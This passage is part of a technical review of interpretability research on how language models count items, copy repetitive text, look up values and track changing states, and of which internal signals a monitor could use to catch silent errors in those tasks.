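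Earlier in the process, the count does affect the answer, at least in some models. Dai and Fan changed the activations at every item from a chosen point onwards, so that each item carried a count up to eight higher or lower than its own. If the model relied entirely on these activations, raising the count by one would raise the answer by one, giving a slope of 1. The table gives each model's largest slope, its capacity and the results of a transplant experiment described below. Dai and Fan report held-out tests of the transplant on three models.

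| Model | Capacity, answering at once | Answer shift per item | Transplanted count continued exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0.43 | 10 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 0.20 | 7 of 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 0.52 | 9 of 20 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 0.07 | – |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 0.02 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 0.05 | – |

In the three models that responded, the effect appeared only around the middle of the network. Equally large random edits at those layers had no effect or moved the answer the other way, except at one layer of gpt-oss-20b, where a random edit also had some effect. At the first probed layer, which gives the cleanest reading of the count, the slope was zero in all six models, apparently because later layers work out the count again from the tokens. The three unresponsive models may use the count at layers between the four that Dai and Fan probed, or in a form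 that the edit did not change.

Past the limit, the slope fell to 0.1 or less everywhere. In Gemma 4 26B, random edits now moved the answer strongly, but edits to the count did not. Dai and Fan conclude that the state has become fragile and no longer responds to its own count.

The transplant experiment tests how a model carries its count forward. Suppose one row has 20 letters and another has 12. The researchers copy the activations of the last few letters of the shorter row into the end of the longer one, leave its text unchanged, and then append five letters. A model that recounts the letters should answer 25, and one that continues from the transplanted count should answer 17.

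In gpt-oss-20b, copying the activations of the last eight items, from layer 8 upwards, made the model continue from the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 new cases and within one item in 12. Copying four items or fewer had no effect, so the count does not pass from item to item in a single vector. In Gemma 4 26B, twelve items had to be copied. Copying a row's own activations back into it changed nothing, and activations from the middle of a row carried the count reached at that point. Hasani and colleagues had found that the count is passed along in the same way in lists of at most nine items. In Gemma 4 26B, the same edit also moves the state in an object-tracking task.

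These results show that three of the models use their internal count. They also show that probe placement matters. The last token is a convenient place to read the count, but by then the model no longer uses the number that a linear probe finds there.

### Separating count from length

The probes may be detecting length instead of count when the rows contain identical letters, as with Venkatesh's apples. Dai and Fan addressed this with mixed sequences, in which a target item appears *k* times in a row of *L* items, and *k* and *L* vary independently.

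Separate probes recovered the count of the target (*R*² of 0.70 to 0.99) and the length of the sequence (*R*² of 0.37 to 1.00). The two directions were mostly nearly perpendicular, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.42. The models thus represent a count of the target that is distinct from length, though some do so less precisely than others. Probes trained on rows of identical letters did not work on the mixed sequences, which suggests that they had learned something specific to those rows, possibly including their length.

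The models answered correctly only 10 to 48 percent of the time on this task, even though every count was far below their limit for counting identical letters. A probe trained on the mixed sequences was within one item of the right count in 43 to 86 percent of cases, which beat the model's own answers in four of the six models. It gave the exact count in only 19 to 29 percent of cases, and was right more often than the model itself in only three of the six, by at most 16 percentage points. A monitor using this probe could detect that an answer is far off, but it could seldom give the right number.

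### Crowding at high counts

Bai and Mehrotra describe the failure differently in *Count Me If You Can*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. In two models with about 30 billion parameters, they found that the count stays linearly recoverable at high counts even when the answer is wrong. However, the average activations for neighbouring high counts lie three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. High counts also become unstable near the output. Suppressing parts of some late MLP blocks raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20 percent without reducing accuracy on low ones. By contrast, when Ait Hou and colleagues reversed a late MLP block in Qwen2.5-32B, they spoiled more answers than they repaired.

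The finding that a count remains recoverable past the limit is mostly compatible with the finding that probes almost never give the exact count there. If a reading rises by 0.4 for each item instead of 1, it still follows the count, and a probe trained at those lengths could correct the scale by multiplying the reading by 2.5. The same slope also puts neighbouring counts 2.5 times closer together along the probe's direction. Dai and Fan's early slopes of 0.32 to 0.51 correspond to crowding by a factor of two to three, not far below what Bai and Mehrotra found.

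"Recoverable" is also a weaker standard than "exact". Stretching the scale magnifies the errors along with the signal, so a probe's estimates could correlate closely with the count and still be off by two or three. Two points remain open. Bai and Mehrotra's high counts may lie partly within their models' capacity, where Dai and Fan's probes also work. The gain from suppressing late MLP blocks also implies an exact count is sometimes still present late in the network, because removing interference cannot restore a lost count. Dai and Fan's results do not rule this out, since the probes were never trained on lengths past the limit.

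Crowding alone also doesn't show that a computation has failed. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between internal representations of written numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. At every layer in the upper half of both networks, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between *n* and *n* + 1 is ln((*n* + 1)/*n*), or roughly 1/*n*. The numbers 50 and 51 are then 4.8 times closer together than 10 and 11, a ratio within Bai and Mehrotra's range. Written numbers may not behave like running counts, but the comparison shows that large numbers can be crowded in a model that is working correctly.

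The scatter of activations among prompts with the same count matters as much as the spacing between counts. If both shrink to a fifth, neighbouring counts remain just as easy to tell apart. The instability that Bai and Mehrotra report suggests that the scatter does not shrink enough. Spacing is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Cacioli found the same logarithmic pattern for durations and distances, yet both models performed at chance when comparing them.

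### What could trigger an alarm

None of these studies tested an alarm on long sequences. The nearest test is the work on images by El-Shangiti and colleagues, who also found that the true count becomes readable earlier in the network than the model's answer. But they trained their probes on every count that occurred in the images, none above nine, so the experiment gives little evidence about counting beyond a model's capacity.

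Crowding would be the hardest sign for a monitor to use, because measuring it takes many prompts at each count and a monitor receives only one set of activations at a time. Checking whether those activations fall in a region known to be crowded would amount to checking whether the count is high, and a high count can be correct.

A gap between the early and late readings is more promising, because a monitor can compute it from a single run without knowing the right answer. This use is only an inference from Dai and Fan's slopes, which imply that the gap would grow by about 0.7 to 2.2 for each item past the model's limit. A model with a capacity of 50 would then have a gap of 3 to 11 at 55 items. Since the typical error of a reading within capacity is as high as 3.2 items, the monitor might miss mistakes just past the limit.

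The cause of the gap is also unclear. The probes' training data ended at each model's capacity, so the early and late readings may diverge because the model has lost count or because the probes weren't trained on such long inputs. Researchers could help settle this by training the probes only up to half the capacity. If the gap appeared at that point, while the model was still counting correctly, it would be a response to unfamiliar lengths.

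The simplest option is to measure a model's capacity in advance and flag every count beyond it, which requires only a rough idea of the length. Nobody has tried this in ordinary use, but its performance on the original prompts can be calculated from the measured accuracies. Dai and Fan checked their fitting method with accuracies of 96 percent below the limit and 12 percent above it. With those values, 88 percent of the flagged answers would be wrong. If half of all prompts exceeded the limit, the rule would catch 96 percent of the errors. If only one prompt in fifty exceeded it, the rule would catch 31 percent, because most errors would then be occasional mistakes on shorter rows.

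The larger problem is that a model has no single limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nine tenths of its capacity when section signs replaced the commas. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to about 95 when counting was its only task, but only to about 63 when it also had to follow a chain of words that point to one another. It followed the chain correctly every time. All six open-weight models failed on mixed sequences at counts they handled easily in rows of identical letters, and an alarm set at their usual capacity would never have gone off.

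## Copying and looking up earlier values

When a model copies a list, every item it has to write is already in the prompt, so it doesn't need to keep a running total. Even so, leading models miscopy long repetitive inputs, and small models often pick the wrong word when a prompt contains two competing ones. Both tasks depend on attention heads that find the right earlier position.

### How a model copies

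Suppose a model is copying a row of digits and the text so far is "7 3 9 5 : 7 3". *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains the next step with two attention layers. In the first, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of 9 records that it follows a 3. In the second, an induction head compares the current token, 3, with these records, attends to the match at 9, and raises the logit of 9. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this combination of matching and copying. It also reports signs of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes on the position of a previous occurrence of the current token.

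*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) replaced the outputs of such heads with their averages and found that the heads matter for verbatim copying. Copying a word's meaning depended on a different set of heads.

If the text is "a a a a : a a", three of the four source letters follow an *a*, and so does the colon. The induction head therefore finds three matches for copying another *a* and one for stopping, however many letters the model has already copied. With 300 source letters, the ratio is 299 to one.

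Position encodings alone do not solve this. An attention head outputs a weighted average, Σ α*ⱼ***v***ⱼ*, of vectors from earlier positions, with weights α*ⱼ* that add up to one. If the vectors are all the same, their average is that vector, whatever the weights. Rotary encoding, the usual method in current models, changes only the weights. A prompt of one repeated token therefore produces the same hidden state at every position, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) proves.

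The length of a run can therefore affect the output only through a different token, such as a marker at the start of the text. If a head spreads its attention equally over the marker and *n* letters, the marker's share is 1/(*n* + 1). Adding an eleventh letter lowers this share by 0.0076, but adding a 301st lowers it by only 0.000011.

### Activations that become nearly identical

Differences this small can disappear in a model's arithmetic. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared prompts that were identical except that one repeated the last token one more time. They proved that the final activations of two such prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, if the effect of position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between two rows of ones approached the limit of numerical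 precision at around 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to wrongly answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits.

Dai and Fan could still read a rough count at similar lengths, perhaps because commas separated the letters in their rows.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, prove a stronger result for a narrower class of models. In these models, position only adds a term to the attention scores, and this term is constant beyond some distance. The proof assumes that the model sums attention terms one at a time and rounds after each addition. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a sum of ones stops growing there. Once the sums in every layer have stopped changing, another repeat leaves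 all the logits unchanged, so the model either makes a mistake before the end of a long copy or never stops.

In that case, the residual stream would be identical at the last correct letter and the first surplus one, so no probe could tell the two positions apart. The theorem does not cover rotary encoding, but small models that use it also fail in practice. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, the rotary models copied runs of a single letter correctly only 26 percent of the time on average, and models with the other four standard encodings did worse.

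A two-layer model with a different encoding copied every test string correctly up to 2,000 letters. Its encoding also rotates the vectors that attention averages. This rotation labels each position with the remainders left when its distance from a marker is divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The labels first repeat after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions. Accuracy on random strings averaged 98 percent between 2,008 and 5,000 letters and fell to 0.35 percent at 5,008. The model evidently relied on the labels, since its accuracy collapsed once they began to repeat.

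A monitor could test for collapsed activations without knowing the right answer. It would run the prompt again with one repeated item removed and check whether the final activations change by more than rounding error. If they do not, the model cannot distinguish the two prompt lengths. A larger change would not guarantee that the model copies correctly.

### Repeats that resemble a first token

Long runs of one token also disturb attention. Models tend to give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in Llama-2-7B. Heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the resulting output marks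 it as first. Two neurons in the next layer's MLP block respond to this mark by adding very large values to the residual stream, and later layers then attend heavily to that position.

In a long run of one repeated token, each copy can attend to almost nothing but copies of itself, so the first layer marks it as a first token too. Setting the two neurons to zero reduced the norm (the length of the residual vector) for both the true first token and the repeats. Triggering the effect took 450 repeats in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

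A monitor could read this norm with almost no extra compute, and without a trained probe or a correct answer. But the norm indicates certain inputs rather than errors. In Llama-2, repeating "dust" does not produce the effect, while the two different tokens "Sch Com" do. The failures that follow are often easy to see anyway, because the model drifts into unrelated text. The thresholds are also far above the lengths at which many models lose count, and Venkatesh found no comparable disturbance in his lists of ten words.

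### Where exact copying fails

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two copying tasks in June 2026. The models had to reproduce strings made up of two different symbols in one task and turn 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list in the other. All five made mistakes on inputs well within their context windows, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50 percent.

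To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 tokens and then flipped some tokens at random. In all three models they tested this way, accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed intact. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast with strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Leading models copied random letters almost perfectly, but when copying long runs of one letter, they often wrote too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 also returned 112 empty replies, none for random strings.

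Wen and colleagues think models mix two methods of copying. A model can find the last few tokens it wrote in the source and copy the token that follows, which becomes unreliable when the source repeats itself. It can also work out its position and fetch the token there, which may not work at lengths beyond those it was trained on. They prove that two layers are enough to copy by position, so the mixture seems to result from training rather than a lack of capacity.

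They found traces of both methods in a small two-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols. In a failed copy, the head in the last layer attended to the right position and also to wrong positions nearby, spaced at regular intervals. A monitor could measure how far a copying head's attention spreads over source positions that hold different tokens. But the published attention maps are individual examples, so they do not show how often the same spread occurs in correct copies.

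Dai and Fan tested copying with the rows of letters from their counting study. Two models had to pass each row, unchanged, to a software tool. One model, with a counting capacity of 352, accurately copied rows of up to 420 items. On longer rows it left out blocks of a round number of items, so its copies were 50 to 200 items short. The other, with a counting capacity of only 89, accurately copied rows of up to 448 items. On longer rows it duplicated material, adding as many as 475 items. These failures are silent because the tool receives an ordinary-looking list of the wrong length. The experiment does not show whether the models misread the row, lost their place or missed the stopping point.

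Ordinary code can check verbatim copying by comparing the output with the source, so a monitor hardly needs activations for this. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) presents CopyGen, a tool that makes this comparison during generation. It detects when a model starts to copy, proposes the source passage and checks each new token against it. CopyGen improved exact copying in several models without retraining. Dai and Fan suggest avoiding the problem by passing the tool a reference to the stored data. Activations could be more useful when it is unclear which earlier value the model should copy.

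### Looking up one value among several

To look up a value, a model has to find a key in the prompt and copy the token that goes with it. Large models do this reliably when the keys are distinct. Dai and Fan gave three large models tables of up to 1,000 word–number pairs and asked for one entry. All three models answered correctly at every table size.

Karim and colleagues made lookup harder by adding competing values, and tested mainly models with two to three billion parameters. In the KEY1 task, the filler repeats KEY2's word twelve times. Qwen2.5-3B solved this task 99.9 percent of the time with 128 tokens of filler, 11 percent with 256 and 0.3 percent with 512. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B still solved it 99.8 percent of the time with 1,024 tokens. The second task gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first.

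The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. Either the model outputs something that is not among the roughly fifty candidate words, or it outputs the wrong candidate. Two margins between logits separate these cases:

- The gate gap is the highest logit of any candidate minus the highest logit of any other token. If it is negative, the model does not give a candidate as its answer.
- The value gap is the logit of the right candidate minus the highest logit of any wrong one. If it is negative, the model prefers a wrong candidate.

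Suppose the correct answer, "apple", has a logit of 11, "banana" has 13, and a closing bracket has 9. The gate gap is 13 − 9 = 4, so the model answers with a candidate. The value gap is 11 − 13 = −2, so it answers "banana".

Wrong candidates made up 65 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's errors with 256 tokens of filler and about 97 percent with 512 or 1,024. But when the filler was a single repeated token, accuracy was 3 percent at 128 tokens, and at 1,024 every error was a non-answer. Checking the output against the candidate list would catch those errors, so the silent failures come mainly from the competing words.

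### What the probe and the repair show

A last-layer probe recovered the right word in 74 percent of the cases where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong one. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model has the answer but fails to use it. However, the right word appears in the prompt, so we would expect the activations to contain some trace of it. The probe may have recovered the link between KEY1 and "apple", or only the fact that "apple" occurred.

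The 2 percent expected from guessing is too low a baseline for deciding between these possibilities. It assumes a random choice among about fifty candidates, but the prompt assigns only two of them to keys. A probe that detected those two words, but not which key each belonged to, would be right half the time. It could do better by choosing the less frequent word, because the filler repeats only KEY2's word. In the second task, the probe's accuracy was 35 percent, about what a random choice among three assigned values would give. A stronger test would make both words equally frequent, swap their keys and check whether the probe's answer changes to match.

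The probe's accuracy was 2 percent at the embedding layer and just 8 percent halfway through the network, so the right word becomes readable at the final token only in the later layers. That word may be the model's second choice. With 256 tokens of filler, the average value gap was only −1.8, which makes the leading wrong word about six times as probable as the right one. Comparing the probe with the model's second choice would show whether the activations contain information that the output probabilities don't.

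The patching results also support a more limited conclusion than the one Karim and colleagues draw. They copied activations from runs with random filler, which the models handle better, into runs with competing words. Copying activations from late attention layers moved the answer towards the right word, by up to 36 percent of the gap between the two runs in Gemma 2 2B. Copying the last MLP block's output moved it away from the right word in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma, which they interpret as MLP blocks corrupting the answer. But the block's original output in the failing runs favoured the right word more than the output copied from the better runs, so a change in that block does not explain the failure.

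With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the KEY1 task, and from 0 to 76 percent on the second task. This shows that distance from the assignment matters, since the model already solves the KEY1 task at 128 tokens. Because restating puts a fresh copy of the value close to the question, we still can't tell whether the value was available in the failed runs. The researchers planned controls that restate something irrelevant or a wrong value, but they report results only for correct restatements.

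The repair also has exceptions. On the second task with 2,048 tokens of filler, it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy only from 0 to 0.3 percent. Karim and colleagues attribute this to non-answers, but the average value gap also remained negative, at −1.35. In a more natural task with written notes, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 43.5 percent of the time even without filler, so distance cannot be the main problem there. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the value raised its accuracy from 43 to 60 percent.

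### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, to distinguish having a value from using it. Available information is how much the activations reveal about the right value, and used information is how much the model's chosen candidate reveals about it.

Suppose the right word is "apple", "banana", "cherry" or "date", each equally likely. Identifying it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 2 bits are available if the activations always determine the word. If the model answers "apple" whenever the right word is "apple" or "banana", and "cherry" whenever it is "cherry" or "date", it is right half the time. Its answer rules out two of the four words, so the model uses 1 bit. The ratio of used to available information is 0.5.

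For real models, the researchers estimate a minimum for the used information from the error rate ε. With *M* equally likely candidates, it is at least

log₂ *M* − *h*(ε) − ε log₂(*M* − 1),

where *h*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). In the run used for probing, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word first among the candidates 25.5 percent of the time. With *M* = 50 and ε = 0.745, this gives about 0.64 bits. The same formula gives about 3.35 bits for the probe's 74 percent.

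These two numbers do not establish the ratio. The first covers all trials, while the second covers only those in which the model chose a wrong candidate, so Karim and colleagues treat the second as a rough proxy. The first is also only a minimum. A model that always swapped "apple" with "banana" and "cherry" with "date" would never be right, but its answers would still carry the full 2 bits. Both estimates require many trials with known answers, so neither can detect a failure in a single run.

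### What a monitor could compute

The value gap has the same limitation. It classifies errors neatly in an experiment, but computing it requires the right answer, and a monitor with that answer could simply compare it with the output. Other quantities need less:

| Quantity | What the monitor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gate gap | Logits and a list of possible answers | Misses wrong candidates |
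| Gap between the top two candidates | Logits and a list of possible answers | Does not show which candidate is right |
| Disagreement between probe and output | Activations and a probe trained on solved examples | The probe may be wrong too |
| Effect of blanking out the evidence | A second run and the location of the evidence | A changed answer can still be wrong |

The probe would give the right correction less often as the filler gets longer, and its false alarm rate would depend on how often it is wrong on trials that the model gets right.

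Blanking out the evidence needs no access to activations. If the answer stays the same when a placeholder replaces KEY1's value, the model probably did not rely on it. Karim and colleagues use a related method to audit written reasoning. One model lists its claims and the passages that support them, and a second model estimates how likely each claim is with the passages visible and with them blanked out. The audit flags claims whose passages add too little support for the stated confidence. With Mistral-7B and 2,048 tokens of filler, 99.5 percent of the answers that passed were right, compared with 64 percent of those it flagged. With 1,024 tokens, where errors were rare, it flagged 45 percent of all answers, and 97 percent of the flagged answers were right.

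## Tracking things that change

A model can look up a value that the text states, but when the text describes changes, the current value may not be stated anywhere. Suppose Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, and Box 2 a clock and a jar. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, takes the jar out of Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. Box 1 now holds the peach, the watch and the apple, but no single sentence lists all three. Working out the current situation from a starting point and a series of changes is called state tracking. Models need it to follow the variables in a program or the files an agent has moved. A model that loses track of the apple and answers "the peach and the watch" gives no sign that it missed something.

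### Why a fixed number of layers sets a limit

Shuffled cups are a harder case, because the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough to work out the final order.

A person would follow the swaps one at a time. In a model, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so at one swap per layer a 26-layer model could follow at most 26. A model could follow more by combining swaps. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two has the same effect as moving the first cup to the end, so one layer can merge each pair of neighbouring changes into a single change. The next layer can then merge the results in pairs. Eight changes need three layers this way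 and 100 need seven, but a long enough sequence still needs more layers than the model has.

For three cups, a constant number of layers can be enough however long the sequence of moves is, because two tallies determine the final order. Nobody knows such a shortcut for rearrangements of five objects, a problem known as S5. If one existed, TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most complexity theorists believe to be different, would be equal. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* shows that the same limit applies to state-space models, even though they pass a compact state from token to token. Writing out its reasoning loosens the limit for a model, because it runs through its layers again for each token it writes.

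### Models trained on shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mainly one with 160 million parameters, directly on this problem, using sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. To see what the models had learned, they probed every layer for the current order of the objects and patched in activations from longer and longer stretches of the sequence. They found no sign that the models apply changes one by one. Some models merge neighbouring changes, as described above. Others first work out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then merge changes to find which of the remaining orders is correct. The order of the training data could determine which method a model learned.

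Both methods make monitoring harder. After three layers of merging, the activations at one position encode the combined effect of only the last eight changes, rather than the current order. On a long sequence, a probe for the current order would fail there even if the model went on to answer correctly.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then got worse abruptly. In the models that use the even-or-odd shortcut, the even-or-odd part of the answer stayed right at greater lengths than the full order did. At those lengths, an alarm that compared an even-or-odd probe with the answer would not go off, because the two would agree even though the full order was wrong.

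During training, these models saw the correct order after every step, which ordinary text rarely provides. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of their values. They varied how often the sessions printed values. The less often they did, the worse the model tracked swaps, and it never learned to follow arbitrary reshuffles.

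A version of the recurrent network DeltaNet whose internal state can change sign learned the reshuffles and tracked them correctly in sequences well beyond its training lengths. A single head in layer 12 did the tracking. Restricting that head lowered accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer did not change it. A monitor for such a network could focus on that one head.

### No running record in pretrained models

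In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a running record in models trained on ordinary text and code. Their stories have seven boxes, 100 possible objects and up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the last token of that sentence. Global probes predicted which box, if any, held each object. Local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box in question. On the objects that a story mentions, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B scored below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set could identify which objects the story had mentioned, so that information was present but not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B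 showed the same pattern.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel when the question arrives. If a model instead recorded each box's contents when an operation changed them, probes on the box number in that operation should find those contents. For CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box at that point, and 87 percent of the objects they reported were not there. If a model applied the operations in order, one layer after another, once it reached the question, the box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. This did not happen, even in stories that the model answered correctly.

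One weakness is that the models were often wrong in this setting, so they may have had no record of the boxes' contents for a probe to find. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in at most 29 percent of stories. Llama-3.1-70B did much better when the prompt included two solved examples, but the probing prompts left these out.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) avoids this problem with an easier task. Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. Asked about Box R, Gemma 2 9B always ranked the sock first among the candidates. Patching showed that the information about the sock comes straight from the sentence that first mentions it. If the model had rewritten its record after the swap, that information should have come through the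 updated box instead. Information about the boxes travels separately, through the swap sentence, and determines which earlier position the model attends to.

They traced this process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With only those heads working normally, accuracy was 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. Results were consistent with more boxes and with an additional irrelevant swap. So a lack of skill does not explain the missing record, at least when only one swap is relevant.

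### A removal tag with no box attached

Removing an object is a special problem for a model that gathers everything at the end, because the object's name is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle this with a tag, a pattern in the activations at the object's name that makes the model less likely to answer with that object.

The tag applies to every box. After an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, the jar also became less likely, relative to other objects, as an answer about Box 1. Probes could also read a removal signal at the box number, more accurately than at the object's name. Erasing the signal at the object's name in early layers made the removed object reappear in the answer, but erasing it at the box number changed nothing. A monitor that read the signal at the box number would therefore be tracking information the model does not use to answer.

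Each object occurs only once in the original stories, so a tag that doesn't specify a box is enough. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the tag would fail in three situations, and wrote 300 stories for each. They erased the tag in the stories where the model had wrongly omitted the object. The table shows how often each model failed and how many of those failures the erasure repaired at its most effective layer.

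| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failed / repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% / 66% | 49% / 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% / 73% | 27% / 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% / 24% | 1% / 50% |

The first two rows support the account well. The tag explains less of the third situation, where the model also has to get the order of two operations right. The 50 percent figure for Llama-3.1-70B in that situation is based on about three failures.

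The repair would be hard to use because erasing the tag also brings back objects that really were removed in the text. A monitor would first have to detect whether a given removal was one of the problem cases.

### What a monitor could see before the question

If a model keeps no running record, there may be no faulty state to observe partway through a story. The error arises when the model is asked the question and combines the operations wrongly. A probe that looked for a weakened state during the story would then find none, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

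A monitor could make the model gather a box's contents early. At intervals, it could append a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the" in a side run, read the answer and discard the run. Each prompt would take a short extra pass, so checking seven boxes would take seven. This would show what the model would answer at that point, but not whether the answer is right. To get a disagreement signal, the monitor would still need a more accurate reading of the contents than the model's own, and the local probes do not provide one. At the last token in CodeLlama-13B, the probes recovered 63 percent of the objects in the box, and 43 percent of their predicted objects were not in it.

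Knowing the mechanism also makes it possible to check for risky stories without reading activations while the model runs, since the study of activations has already identified the risky pattern. A program that reads the operations could flag any story in which two boxes hold objects with the same name, or in which the text describes removing an object from the wrong box. But the failure rates would have to come from the model being checked. For Llama-3.1-70B, if the program flagged every object that is removed and put back, 99 in 100 of those flags would be false alarms.

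### A state that moves while the text stays readable

Dai and Fan found that later sentences carry some information about earlier changes. In their task, three to five objects start at named locations, and each line swaps the contents of two locations without naming the objects. When answering immediately, Gemma 4 26B located moved objects correctly 100 percent of the time after one swap, 88 to 94 percent after two, and 40 to 75 percent after three or four. It always reported the last swap correctly, and when the prompt stated the final positions, it answered 83 to 100 percent of location questions correctly. Since the model could process the text and the question, the failure lies in updating the positions.

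The researchers then used the same transplant on histories of two swaps that they had used on counts. The donor history differed from the original only in its first swap. They copied the activations on the line describing the second swap, which has the same words in both histories, from the donor into the original. If those activations encoded only their own line, the copy should have made no difference.

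Copying the donor's activations moved the reported locations towards the donor's version in 28 to 59 percent of questions, depending on the condition. In a control that wrote the model's own activations back, the model gave those same locations by mistake 13 to 39 percent of the time. The difference was largest with three objects and a replaced first swap (56 against 16 percent), and much smaller with four objects and an omitted first swap (47 against 39 percent). When asked which locations the first swap had named, the model gave the true ones in all 48 histories of every condition. So a model can represent the situation incorrectly and still quote the text accurately, and a monitor that tested only its recall would miss the error.

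In a first version, Dai and Fan used two histories that differed in the last swap, and copied that swap's own line. All 144 location answers changed, but the model also misreported what the line said. Dai and Fan discarded this edit because it had replaced the text as well as the state.

With reasoning turned on, the model went back through the history and placed the object correctly in 38 of 39 edited runs. The only trace of the edit was that the reasoning was about 40 percent longer. Extra length would be a poor warning sign by itself, since harder questions also lengthen reasoning.

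This result is compatible with the finding that models keep no running record if partial information about earlier changes passes along whole lines of tokens without any place holding the full situation. Tang and colleagues probed one token at a time, while the transplant covered a line of twelve or thirteen tokens. Copying all the donor's activations moved 65 to 92 percent of the answers, so much of what determines them lies outside that line. The tasks also differ. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models could do without a running record because each operation names the object it affects, whereas Dai and Fan's swaps name only locations. The swaps in Oh and Demberg's task do not name objects either, but a single swap determines the answer there. Dai and Fan ran the experiment on only one model, and nobody has yet run the global and local probes on it.

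### A hidden state that a probe can read

An experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B used about 4,000 simulated sessions on a login page. Three failed attempts lock the account, logging out resets the count, and breaking a rule puts the session in a permanent error state. The name of the current state never appears in the text, and the third failure produces the same message as the first two. A logistic regression on the model's activations correctly identified the session's state, out of six, 88.6 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the transcript was right 76.9 percent of the time, and always guessing the most common state was right 20 percent of the time.

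The activations also reflect the order of events. When the same events in another order would lead to a different state, the probe was right 80.8 percent of the time, while any method that ignored order could be right at most 60.4 percent.

Most of these states follow from a single recent event, so this may not be the running record that was missing from the box stories. For example, a successful login leaves the user logged in whatever happened before, and the model can find that event by attention, without updating anything step by step. But the model has to add up failed login attempts, and here the probe failed. In the order-dependent cases, it told two failures from a locked account only 50.8 percent of the time, which is about chance. Stating the rules in the prompt raised this to 56 percent.

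The probe's wrong readings had high confidence and tended to err in the same direction. Right after a failed attempt, the probe correctly identified the two-failure state 82 percent of the time. After five to eight uneventful turns, it did so only 10 percent of the time and mostly classified the account as locked. An observer might conclude that the model now represented the account as locked.

A simple check gives evidence against that conclusion. Two new probes, each trained on half of the data, agreed on only 34 percent of the cases that the original probe got wrong. If the activations encoded a definite but false state, both probes should have found it. So the model probably holds no count in these cases, and the probe's output is a guess. The lean towards "locked" suggests that the guess isn't random. Long quiet stretches may be more common in locked sessions, in which case the probes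 would have learned to rely on them.

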